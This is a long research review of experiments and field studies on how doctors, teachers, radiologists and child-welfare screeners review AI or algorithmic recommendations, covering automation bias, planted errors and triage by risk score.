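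People used the documents less often when they had written explanations, but returned to the documents when an explanation seemed thin or flawed. People who trusted the AI more tended to rely on its explanations, while those who trusted it less went to the evidence. An explanation can therefore replace a check as well as assist one. An employer who wants reviewers to read the source might show it first and hide the AI's summary until they ask for it, though Warren and colleagues did not test that order.

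Low-effort checks are hard to provide for strategic decisions. An executive can verify last year's revenue in an acquisition proposal, but not the savings that the merger is supposed to bring in five years. An explanation of that forecast can be clear and well sourced even though its central claim can't be checked.

### Monitors who corrected the worst advice least

*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) tested whether human reviewers stop large errors, which supporters of oversight might accept as enough even if reviewers miss many small ones. The 292 participants, most of them students in Switzerland, predicted American pupils' percentile scores on a national maths test from a short profile of each pupil. They could choose to get predictions from a statistical model or from another person, and the researchers made the two equally accurate. One group had to submit the prediction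 unchanged, and the other could adjust it first.

The people who could adjust the predictions did so 63% of the time, so they weren't just approving them. Their changes made the predictions slightly worse, with an average error of 18.0 percentiles, compared with 17.4 for the group that couldn't change anything.

Participants also intervened less when the prediction was far off, which is when intervening would have helped most. Sele and Chugunova counted a prediction as a large error if it missed the true score by at least 26 percentiles. Participants adjusted 60% of these predictions and 64% of the others. When they made a change, they moved the predictions with large errors by 9.6 percentiles on average and the others by 11.3.

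The set-up probably explains much of this. The participants saw the same facts as the model and never learned how any pupil had actually done. When a prediction was very wrong, the pupil had usually done much better or worse than those facts suggested, and nothing on the screen could have revealed it. A teacher who knew the pupil might have caught the error. A company that gives its reviewers only the information the model already has should expect a similar result, however carefully they work.

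The right to adjust still raised the share of participants who chose the model over a person from 66% to about 73%, and participants who had it were more confident in their predictions. When asked how often a person should monitor algorithms that make important decisions, participants gave an average answer of 75 on a scale from 0 (never) to 100 (always). Sele and Chugunova describe this as a trade-off, since human involvement can make people accept a system while making its decisions less accurate. For a company introducing a good model, wider use might be worth more than the lost accuracy, but people's greater confidence is not evidence that the system is safer.

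### Teachers who reviewed an AI's grade

The students in Zurich had no special knowledge of American pupils. Trials with physicians and an experiment with teachers have tested whether professionals review faulty advice better. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek schoolteachers to review a grade of 5 out of 10 on a piece of schoolwork. The grade was always wrong. In the harsh version, four of the pupil's five answers were correct, so the fair grade was 8. In the lenient version, only one was correct, so the fair grade was 2. A list showed the teachers which answers were right. The researchers randomly told some teachers that a colleague had given the grade and others that an AI had.

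When the grade was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague ended up an average of 1.38 points away from the fair grade, compared with 1.58 points for those who thought it came from an AI. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated that the AI label widened this gap by 0.30 points, or 22% of the gap under the human label. When the grade was too lenient, the label made no significant difference, but the estimate was imprecise, with a 95% interval from a gap 0.63 points smaller under the AI label to one 0.41 points larger.

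The gap is more worrying than the effect of the label. The original grade was three points off, and the teachers had a list they could use to work out the right one. They still left about half of the error in place in the harsh version and about 60% in the lenient one. Some may have had other reasons to give a middling grade, such as wanting to encourage a weak pupil. Even so, the result means that a wrong starting grade can pull an experienced professional's judgement towards it, whoever supposedly gave it.

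The AI label had a clear effect among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology, but not among those who were older, had only a first degree or felt less confident. The differences between these groups are uncertain, but they do not support the idea that staff who know technology well will be the most critical reviewers.

Goulas and colleagues think that teachers let the harsh AI grade stand because they saw the AI as competent and responsible for its decision. The evidence for this is weaker, because the researchers asked about these perceptions only after the teachers had given their grades, and in both versions teachers rated human graders as more able than the AI. Several teachers commented that a fair grade depends on facts such as a pupil's illness, learning difficulties or family circumstances, which a grading system would not know but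 a reviewer could add. The experiment included no such facts, so it could not show whether teachers would have used them well.

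## Doctors and AI: faulty advice, second opinions and screening by risk

In medicine, researchers can often check a decision against a later diagnosis or a specialist panel's judgement. When radiologists saw predictions from an AI that was more accurate than most of them, their own accuracy did not improve on average. Doctors who received deliberately wrong advice often followed it, and experience only partly protected them. But in a Swedish breast-screening trial, where AI determined how many radiologists read each scan, the radiologists found more cancers with less work.

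### Radiologists with an AI's predictions

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. For each patient, the radiologists gave the probability of abnormalities such as an opacity in the lungs and said whether they would recommend treatment or a follow-up. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw only the X-ray or also the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. The history included the treating doctor's notes and laboratory results.

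The AI was trained on about 224,000 X-rays and used only the image to make its predictions. Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers treated the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists as correct. Some participants assessed different patients in each experimental condition. Others assessed the same patients with and without the AI, so the researchers could see how its prediction changed a radiologist's view of the same X-ray.

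The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When they could see its predictions, the average gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18%, but they became no more accurate on average and took about 4% longer. The clinical history, which the AI lacked, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%. The researchers calculated that combining a radiologist's judgement with the AI's predictions in the best possible way would have been more accurate than using the AI alone.

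On average, the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. The AI's prediction helped when it put the probability of a condition close to zero and did harm when it fell in the middle of the range. It helped radiologists who had been unsure without it and worsened the performance of those who had been confident that the condition was absent. Paying radiologists for accuracy made no significant difference. Experience did not reliably predict who would benefit, but a 2026 analysis by Daniel Martin, which Agarwal and colleagues cite, found larger gains among radiologists with a more realistic view of their own accuracy.

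### Counting the same evidence twice

Agarwal and colleagues attribute the harm to two mistakes, one of which is that radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight. In the model that best fits the data, radiologists gave it about a quarter of the weight it would get in a correct calculation, and gave their own judgement almost full weight. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) re-analysed the same data and also found that radiologists underweighted the AI.

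Radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as separate evidence, although it came from the X-ray they had just examined themselves. This mistake can explain why some judgements got worse. Underweighting the prediction can't, because a person who moves part of the way towards a better answer still ends up closer to it.

Suppose that one in ten patients sent for an X-ray has pneumonia. A radiologist sees a shadow that is six times as common in patients with pneumonia as in patients without it. The odds of pneumonia rise from 1:9 to 6:9, a probability of 40%. The AI's estimate is also 40%, but it is based on the same shadow, so it gives the radiologist no new evidence and the probability should stay at 40%. If the radiologist treats the estimate as independent evidence, the odds rise sixfold again to 36:9, a probability of 80%.

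Now suppose the AI measures the shadow more accurately than the radiologist can and puts the probability of pneumonia at 25%. The radiologist should lower their own estimate to 25%. However, 25% is still well above the 10% for an average patient, so the AI's estimate on its own looks like evidence of pneumonia. A radiologist who forgets that the AI's estimate is based on the same shadow raises their own to 67%.

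The table adds a case in which the AI is confident that the patient is healthy. In every row the radiologist starts with an estimate of 40%, and the AI's estimate is the best one available. The last column shows the result of giving the AI's estimate about a quarter of its full weight, as the radiologists in the experiment did.

| AI's estimate, which is also the correct one | Radiologist who counts the shadow twice | The same radiologist, underweighting the AI |
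|---|---|---|
| 40% | 80% | 52% |
| 25% | 67% | 47% |
| 2% | 11% | 30% |

The pattern matches the experiment's results. When the AI predicted a 20% to 60% chance that a condition was present, radiologists raised their estimates, although a correct calculation would have lowered them. When the AI gave a condition a very low probability, radiologists lowered their estimates, but not by enough.

In this example, underweighting the AI partly protects radiologists who count evidence twice. If a hospital trained them to trust the AI more without correcting the double counting, they would move from the last column to the middle one, doing better on the clearly healthy patient and much worse on the other two.

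Agarwal and colleagues tested and rejected fear of lawsuits as an alternative explanation. Such fear could make radiologists willing to raise an estimate and reluctant to lower one, but they did lower their estimates when the AI was confident that a condition was absent.

The experiment is limited because the specialists' average opinion could be wrong and the AI was an image classifier from 2019. The researchers leave open whether their findings apply to generative AI. Double counting could occur with any model, though, whenever the reviewer and the AI start from the same material. Directors who read a market report and then receive an AI recommendation based on it may think that two sources agree when they have only one.

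### When the AI's result differs and gives no reason

A radiologist has to know what an AI's result is based on to avoid counting the same evidence twice, and an opaque tool does not show this. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, studied how radiologists coped with this in three departments of a large US hospital. One department used an AI tool for breast cancer, one for lung cancer and one for estimating bone age. The tools' results often differed from the radiologists' first judgements without explanation, which left the radiologists less certain than before.

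In only one of the three departments did radiologists regularly let the AI's results influence their final judgement. They put effort into questioning each result and relating it to what they knew. Radiologists in the other two departments did not do this and based their decisions on their own judgement alone, even though an AI also worked on each case. The study observed how radiologists worked, so it is better evidence about who used the tools than about whose diagnoses improved.

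Questioning each result takes time, which hospitals often buy these tools to save. The radiologist must also be able to tell a good reason for the difference from a bad one. Trials in which researchers plant errors test that ability more directly.

### Deliberately wrong advice

A 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious a scan looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

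The first two columns of figures below come from the experiment. The last column applies the joint accuracy formula to suggestions that are right 70% of the time, as the 40 in the experiment were.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
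| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The middle column shows the catch rate. Very experienced radiologists caught more than twice as many wrong suggestions as inexperienced ones. They were the only group to do better than a person who accepted every suggestion, by about one percentage point. Inexperienced radiologists corrected 19.8% of the wrong suggestions and wrongly overrode 20.3% of the right ones, which is roughly the pattern that overriding at random would have produced.

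A product that was wrong in 30% of cases would probably not stay in use for long, and a radiologist who knew its record would trust it less. But radiologists may not catch a larger share of the errors made by a more reliable product. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that people monitor automated systems poorly, especially very reliable ones.

Doctors also follow wrong advice from language models, even after training. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues describe a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that taught them to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians got the recommendations unchanged, while the other half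 got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Reviewers scored the diagnoses and reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in.

Physicians with sound advice scored an average of 84.9%, and those with partly faulty advice scored 73.3%, a difference of 11.6 percentage points. The researchers report a larger effect of 14.0 points because their statistical model adjusts for other influences on the scores. Chance can easily make two groups of 22 people unequal, and the adjustment implies that these other influences favoured the group with faulty advice by about 2.4 points.

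Both figures understate the effect of a wrong recommendation on a single case, because they average over all six cases and only three had faulty recommendations. If the errors did not affect the other three cases, physicians scored about 23 points lower on the faulty ones by the raw difference, or 28 by the adjusted one. The averages also include physicians who never consulted ChatGPT. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% in each group did.

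The physicians still caught many of the errors. Those given faulty advice put the correct diagnosis first in 76.1% of all their cases, compared with 90.5% for the others. If the cases with faulty advice were about as hard as the rest, they must have been right in roughly 62% of them. That is well above the rate at which the very experienced radiologists caught errors in the mammogram experiment, although the 62% includes physicians who decided without reading the advice.

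A colleague's mistaken note or a misprint in a textbook might have misled the physicians just as much. Qazi and colleagues did not include a group that received the same errors from a person, so their results can't show whether the effect is specific to AI. A wrong grade misled the Greek teachers described earlier whether they thought it came from an AI or from a colleague, which gives some support to the idea that it isn't.

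The objection matters less to a hospital that relies on doctors to catch errors, because the doctors missed errors whatever the cause. An AI system can also repeat the same error for every doctor who asks about a similar patient, while a colleague's mistaken note usually affects one patient.

The trial had no group of physicians working without ChatGPT, so it shows that faulty advice is worse than sound advice, but not whether an AI with occasional errors is worse than no AI.

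### An AI that gets worse

In those experiments, the share of wrong recommendations was set in advance. In practice, a system can become less accurate, for example when a hospital buys new equipment whose recordings differ from those the system was trained on. Human oversight should be especially valuable then, because the doctor can stop relying on the system.

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, published in npj Digital Medicine in November 2026, tested whether doctors would notice an AI malfunctioning. According to the summary in Neely (2026), *A human in the loop is not a control*, 48 physicians classified heart sounds with the help of an AI whose reliability fell in steps from 90% to 60%, then to 50% and finally to zero. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%.

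Every AI recommendation in the last stage was wrong, so physicians could answer correctly only by overriding the AI. They caught 58% of the wrong recommendations, and about 42% got through. The researchers also deliberately mismatched sounds and visual cues in that stage, so some errors may have come from confusing material rather than trust in the AI.

Only six of the 48 physicians (12.5%) mentioned unprompted that the system had got worse, and only 18 (37.5%) said so when the researchers asked directly. The physicians saw one case at a time, and when a physician and the AI disagree on a single case, either could be wrong. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) likewise concludes that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions.

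A hospital can detect the problem more easily than any one doctor because it can compare thousands of decisions. If doctors who used to disagree with the system on one case in ten begin to disagree on three in ten, something has probably changed, even if no doctor has noticed. This only works while doctors still disagree with bad recommendations often enough for the rate to change. Neely suggests that organisations also plant known errors among real cases and measure how many their own reviewers catch. A hospital would have to make sure that no planted error reached a patient.

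### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A common proposal is to make doctors commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's, a technique called cognitive forcing. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research that supports trying this. Both physicians and members of the general public deferred more to the AI when they saw its recommendation first.

In the heart-sound study, requiring one group of physicians to make their own judgment before seeing the AI's answer did not help. In the final stage, when the AI was always wrong, these physicians were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first.

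Neely's summary does not explain this, but there are plausible explanations. Judging first protects a doctor only if the first judgement is right and the doctor sticks to it. A doctor who is unsure about a faint murmur may write down an answer, see a different one from a system that was reliable an hour earlier, and switch. The procedure gives the doctor no way to tell which answer to doubt. Many of the Greenfields analysts who had already taken a side switched in the same way.

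This may explain why judging first made little difference, but not why that group did worse. If the 48 physicians were split evenly, each group had only 24 members, so the 13-point gap in one stage may be partly due to chance. Because 38% of participants were still in training, the average first judgement may also have been weaker than a specialist's. The Columbia and heart-sound results can both be right, because deferring less to an AI improves accuracy only when the doctor's own answer is better than the AI's.

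Having doctors judge a case before they see the AI's advice still produces a useful record. Once a hospital knows the diagnosis, it can check whether the doctors who changed their minds were right to do so.

### Warnings attached to doubtful advice

A later trial from the Pakistani group gave physicians a hint about which recommendations to doubt, which judging first does not provide. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, asked 72 AI-trained physicians to assess six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

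One group in the trial saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, to give them a rough idea of what to expect from it. For this group, each recommendation also came with a numerical accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light. The rating was the average of scores from three language models of different families. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

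The researchers call this a behavioural nudge, but besides drawing the physicians' attention, the traffic light showed them three other models' assessments of the recommendation. The physicians in effect had a second opinion, and that extra information probably contributed to the improvement. The trial did not test the traffic light and the benchmark figure separately, so either could account for most of the improvement.

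Its success may also depend on the kind of error. The researchers had planted the mistakes, and a capable model can often detect these by working through the same case. Models are less likely to detect an error they would make themselves. In the image experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, the judgements of two networks were more alike than those of a person and a network. If three models share ChatGPT's mistake, the light will be green, and the physician will have one more reason to accept the wrong recommendation.

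A hospital considering such a system would also want to know how accurate the models were without the physician. If their combined rating was very good at finding errors, the hospital could use it to decide which cases need a doctor's full attention, instead of showing it to the doctor as advice on every case.

### Fewer overrides over time

Doctors' use of an AI tool can change over years, which hour-long trials can't show. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists, across more than 100,000 scans, as their hospital system introduced an approved AI tool for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. At first the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots that the AI flagged, but by the second year they rejected only 12%.

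The radiologists may have learned that the tool was reliable, or they may have stopped checking it so carefully. The override rate alone isn't enough to tell which. Suppose that 85% of the flagged clots were real. Radiologists who rejected 30% of the flags would have been wrong in at least half of their rejections, so the early scepticism would have been excessive. But radiologists who rejected only 12% would have wrongly accepted at least 3% of all flags. Whether the later pattern was better would depend on which flags they rejected.

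Patient mortality did not change. This is reassuring but not very informative, because most patients survive a small mistake in reading a scan, so even a noticeable change in diagnostic accuracy might not affect the death rate. Over the same period, the number of scans per radiologist nearly doubled, while the time per scan stayed about the same. The tool may therefore have helped the hospital system handle more scans even if it didn't make diagnoses more accurate.

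Some radiologists rejected half of the AI's flags and others accepted almost all of them, so a patient's protection against a false alarm depended partly on who was on duty. Legal risk could push doctors to accept the AI's advice. Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* that those who disagree may be more likely to lose a malpractice suit.

### Giving each case to the doctor or the AI

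If doctors are bad at combining their own judgement with the AI's, a hospital could stop asking them to do so. Agarwal and colleagues used their data to work out the best way to assign each X-ray to the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. They weighed diagnostic errors against a cost of $10 for the radiologist's time.

For lung opacities, the AI should decide almost every case alone if a missed diagnosis costs less than about $100. If a missed diagnosis costs far more, radiologists should take part in about half of the cases, and in most of those they should not see the AI's prediction. The AI's confident predictions were more accurate than those of radiologists who had seen them, and seeing its uncertain predictions made radiologists less accurate. If radiologists correctly combined the AI's predictions with their own evidence, many more cases would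 go to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction.

In this experiment, having a person decide with an AI recommendation was seldom the best option, though an organisation may present it as the safest. However, the calculation covers only one condition at a time, and a radiologist looking for an opacity may notice something else. Radiologists might also behave differently if they knew the AI had already removed the easy cases.

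Others have reached a similar proposal. Pranav Rajpurkar, who worked on the X-ray experiment, and the cardiologist Eric Topol called for separate roles in a 2025 editorial in the journal *Radiology*. "We're stuck between distrust and dependence," Rajpurkar said in a press release from RSNA (2025), the radiologists' society that publishes the journal. Applied Radiology's *Reimagining AI in Radiology* lists the three arrangements they suggest:

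- the AI gathers the patient's background from the records, and the radiologist then interprets the scan;
- the radiologist interprets the scan, and the AI then drafts the report or recommends follow-up;
- the AI handles routine cases alone, and radiologists take the ambiguous or critical ones.

Leaving routine cases to the AI alone saves the most time, but then no doctor sees the scans that the system wrongly labels as routine. The Swedish screening programme used a version in which a doctor still saw those scans.

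### Sorting mammograms by risk

Sweden normally has two radiologists read every screening mammogram. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the full results of a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this double reading or to screening with AI between April 2021 and December 2022. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the software in the AI group sent some scans to one radiologist and others to two, and helped the radiologists detect cancers.

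Interval cancers are cancers diagnosed between screenings. They include cancers that radiologists missed and fast-growing ones that appeared later. The table combines figures from Epocrates and HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026).

| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
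| Cancers found at screening, as a share of all cancers | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists with AI found a larger share of the cancers and raised no more false alarms. In both groups, about 15 of every 1,000 women without cancer got a false alarm. Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial did show, as it aimed to, that screening with AI was not meaningfully worse on this measure. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) reports that invasive interval cancers were 16% less common with AI.

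Interim results also showed a 44% cut in the radiologists' reading workload, according to a January 2026 report by ecancer. Double reading takes 2,000 readings for every 1,000 women, so a 44% cut leaves about 1,120. Not counting any extra discussion of difficult scans, that would mean about 120 of every 1,000 women had two readers and the other 880 had one.

The rates in the table imply that radiologists found about 340 cancers at screening with AI and about 260 without it, a difference of nearly 80. Interval cancers fell by only 11, from 93 to 82. Most of the additional cancers would therefore not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Many would probably have been found in a later round, and finding them early may have made treatment easier. Some might never have caused harm, and treating those would not have benefited the women. Results from later screening rounds would help show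 how many cancers were of each kind.

### Why sorting differs from a veto

A doctor who can veto each recommendation improves on the AI only by spotting its mistakes, and the trials with planted errors suggest that doctors do this unreliably. In the Swedish trial, the AI's score determined whether one or two radiologists read a scan. A radiologist could therefore still find a cancer in a scan that the AI had scored low, and the immediate effect of a high score for a healthy woman was an unnecessary second reading.

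Suppose that 1,000 scans include eight cancers, and seven of them are among the 120 scans with the highest scores. Sending only those 120 to a second radiologist saves 880 readings. One cancer doesn't get a second reading, but the first radiologist may find it. This works as long as the scores put most of the cancers into the smaller group, even if they are wrong about individual women.

This explains how the programme could save work without missing many more cancers, but not why the radiologists found more. The software's help with detection may have drawn their attention to areas they would have overlooked, and a high score may have made them look more carefully. The trial compared two complete ways of screening, so it can't show how much each part contributed.

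Automation bias could still have occurred, since a radiologist who knows that the software rated a scan low-risk and that nobody else will read it may look less carefully. The results include any such harm because they count the cancers found under the whole arrangement. The trial is therefore stronger evidence about patient safety than an experiment with a few dozen doctors and invented cases, and it also followed real patients until their next screening.

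The trial had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it can't show synergy. It compared radiologists using AI with pairs of unaided radiologists, a harder standard than the single unaided person in most experiments, and the radiologists with AI did better on detection.

Sorting cases by risk depends on being able to check the scores against outcomes. A screening service sees tens of thousands of women and learns within about two years which of them had a cancer that it missed, so it can check whether low scores mean low risk. A bank could test a credit model in a similar way on the loans it grants. A company that makes one large acquisition every few years could ask an AI to rank its proposals by risk, but it would have too few outcomes to know whether the proposals ranked as safe needed less scrutiny.

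## Child-welfare screeners and admissions officers who did not simply follow the score

Call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a risk score to help decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect the county should investigate. For more than a year, a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. The screeners still chose to investigate reports about many of the children whose risk the tool had underestimated. In an experiment at a selective US university, admissions officers made almost the same decisions whichever of two conflicting scores they saw. Both groups seem to have kept many of a model's faults from affecting their decisions, which the doctors who received faulty advice often failed to do. But the admissions officers may have gained little from the scores.

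### How the Allegheny tool works

The county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) explains that it uses more than 100 facts for each child, from records such as earlier child-welfare reports, jail bookings and publicly funded mental health care. The first version made two predictions:

- whether a judge would place the child in foster care within two years if the county investigated;
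- whether someone would report the child again within two years if it did not.

Each prediction became a score from 1 to 20, and the screener saw the highest score for any child in the report. The county dropped the second prediction in late 2018 because it was less closely related to serious abuse and neglect.

The county must investigate some reports, such as those of bodily injury or sexual abuse. Screeners have discretion over most others, which concern matters such as neglect, truancy or a parent's drug use. This second group made up 79% of reports in 2017, according to the department's *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019).

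A screener takes the call, looks up the family in the county's records and recommends whether to investigate. The screener then runs the tool and passes the report to a supervisor, who makes the final decision. A typical report takes 30 to 60 minutes. The investigators who later visit the family never see the score.

In the first version, a foster-care score of 18 or more gave the report a "mandatory screen-in" label. A supervisor could still decide against an investigation but had to document the reason. Between December 2016 and November 2018, the county investigated only 61% of the reports with this label. It also investigated 31% of the reports with low scores.

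Under Allegheny County's current rules, the default is to investigate if the score is 18 to 20 and the household includes a child under 16. The default is not to investigate if the score is 12 or less and all the children are at least seven. In both cases the screener sees a label instead of the score, and supervisors can override the default (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024).

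The tool gives no reasons for its score. The department's review cites interviews with screeners who did not know which facts the tool used or how much each counted. Some ran it again with slightly different data to find out.

### Wrong scores for more than a year

Between August 2016 and December 2017, the tool displayed some wrong scores. When it looked up a family's history, the database sometimes returned zero instead of the true figure, so a parent with several earlier reports could appear to have none. The county discovered the fault some time after the launch. The tool did not automatically check for unusual data, so analysts had to spot such problems by hand. Recalculating the inputs afterwards showed which had been wrong and what score the screener should have seen.

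De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used these recalculated scores to study how screeners had responded to the wrong ones.

| What the screener saw | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| "Mandatory screen-in" label, all cases | 66% |
| "Mandatory screen-in" label that the correct score did not justify | 57% |
| Score of 11 to 15, when the correct score was higher | almost 60% |
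| Score of 11 to 15, all other cases | about 30% |

The clearest result is that screeners investigated cases whose scores were too low about twice as often as other cases with similar displayed scores. Investigators then accepted more than half of the wrongly scored cases for services, compared with 15% of the others. Since the investigators did not know the scores, this is good evidence that the screeners had recognised a real risk.

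The screeners had heard the caller's account and could open the original records, which still showed the correct history. Many had also learned the job before the tool existed. A family with five earlier reports would have worried them whatever the score, even if they did not know the tool was faulty. If the model had given the wrong weight to a correct fact, screeners would have found nothing in the records to contradict the score.

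De-Arteaga and colleagues think that screeners might have found the fault if the tool had displayed its inputs. But screeners might also have trusted that display and stopped checking the original records. In a February 2017 survey, nearly three quarters of screeners said they occasionally saw scores that seemed inaccurate, and another 11% said they often did. The tool nevertheless kept producing wrong scores until the end of the year. Many physicians in the heart-sound study likewise corrected individual cases without reporting that the system had got worse.

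Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022), in a later paper also called *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that the fault had not affected cases at random. Families with underestimated scores tended to be at higher risk than even their correct scores indicated. The researchers therefore compared them with families who had the same correct score and whose screeners had seen it, and found that the odds of an investigation were 1.7 times as high for the families with underestimated scores (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 1.9). Screeners must have been responding to something other than the score, because even a correct score would not have accounted for so many investigations.

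The evidence that screeners resisted scores that were too high is much weaker. Only 41 reports in the later analysis carried an unjustified label, and there are signs that screeners investigated too many of them. In the table above, screeners and supervisors rejected 43% of the unjustified labels and 34% of all labels, so they were only slightly more likely to reject a label when it was unjustified. However, even a correct score is only a prediction, and a supervisor who rejected a correctly calculated label may have had a good reason.

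Most of the errors were also small. Among reports that should have had the label, only 10% had scores that were off by more than five points.

### The gap between Black and white children

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared the county's actual decisions with a hypothetical policy in which the tool decided alone and the county investigated every child with a score of 15 or more, which the tool displayed as high risk. The comparison used the corrected scores, so the technical fault did not count against the tool.

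If workers had followed the tool alone, they would have investigated 71% of Black children and 51% of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. They actually investigated 61.8% and 52.8%, a gap of 9 points.

To find out why, the researchers observed and interviewed 13 caseworkers and supervisors. One caseworker had a report about a family with a score of 20, the highest possible, and a long history with county services. The child was already in custody, so the caseworker saw no use in an investigation. Another report had a score of only 11, but the caseworker recommended an investigation because the report combined an allegation of drug use with young children, untreated dental problems and an earlier truancy case. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a summary of the research, describes a worker who gave no weight to a prison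 term from ten years earlier.

Families who use public services leave more records than families who pay for private ones, and Black families have more contact with public services on average. Workers who discounted old or irrelevant records could therefore narrow the racial gap without meaning to. Some workers intended to narrow it because they thought people were too quick to report Black families.

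After the paper was accepted, the county supplied an updated dataset with fewer errors. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeats the calculations with the updated data. The table shows both sets of results alongside figures from Fogliato and colleagues, who compared reports involving at least one Black child with all other reports.

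| Gap in investigation rates (percentage points) | Tool alone | Workers with the tool | Workers before the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | 20 | 9 | 11.3 |
| Stapleton and colleagues, updated data | 17.9 | 7.1 | 7.8 |
| Fogliato and colleagues | 15 | 9 | 9 |

In all three analyses, the gap was smaller with workers than it would have been with the tool alone, but how much smaller depends on the hypothetical policy. A cut-off of 15 produces nearly the largest gap of any cut-off between 10 and 20. Cheng and colleagues chose it partly because it would have selected about as many children for investigation as the workers did. This is no longer true in the updated data, where the cut-off would have selected about 59% of Black and white children and the workers selected about 47%. Fogliato and colleagues held the share of investigations constant, so their figures of 15 and 9 points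 are probably the fairer comparison, although they used the displayed scores, including the faulty ones.

The updated data also reversed which was more accurate, the tool or the workers. In the first analysis, the tool alone was right for 51.0% of children and the workers for 46.5%. In the second, the tool was right for 48.4% and the workers for 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think the data show which was more accurate.

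Accuracy is hard to measure here. The researchers counted an investigation as correct if the child later entered foster care or someone soon reported the child again. But the county can place a child in foster care only after getting involved with the family, so the decision to investigate affects the outcome used to judge it. Workers also told the researchers they were looking for immediate dangers, such as a home without food, and did not try to predict foster care two years ahead.

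### Whether the tool helped the screeners

The gap was about the same with the tool as before it, except in the first analysis, where it was slightly smaller. The workers may therefore have mainly kept the tool from widening the gap. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) describes it as ironic that the county's tool made decisions more complex and left screeners to protect families by reducing its biases.

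The county views the tool more favourably. Its 2024 review cites research by Rittenhouse and colleagues, who used reports that the tool did not affect as a comparison. They found that the tool reduced the racial gap in investigations of the highest-risk reports from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points. The county has an interest in showing that its tool works, but a randomised trial elsewhere gives its view some support. In *Better Together?* (2025), access to a risk score reduced racial disparities in investigations among low-risk children. Workers who saw a low score may have compared a Black child with other low-risk children instead of relying on a stereotype.

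Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller gap is not necessarily fairer, because a real difference in risk could justify different rates. A smaller gap also doesn't resolve objections to the tool itself. In discussion groups described in the county's review, parents, lawyers and social workers said that such tools extend the surveillance of families and that the money would do more good if it went to families.

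The screeners did use the score. Fogliato and colleagues found that after the launch, the investigation rate rose from 65% to 77% for reports that qualified for the "mandatory" label and fell from 61% to 49% for other reports. The share of investigated reports that led to services rose from 14% to 17%. The tool may have helped screeners choose better cases, though other changes in the same period could also have contributed.

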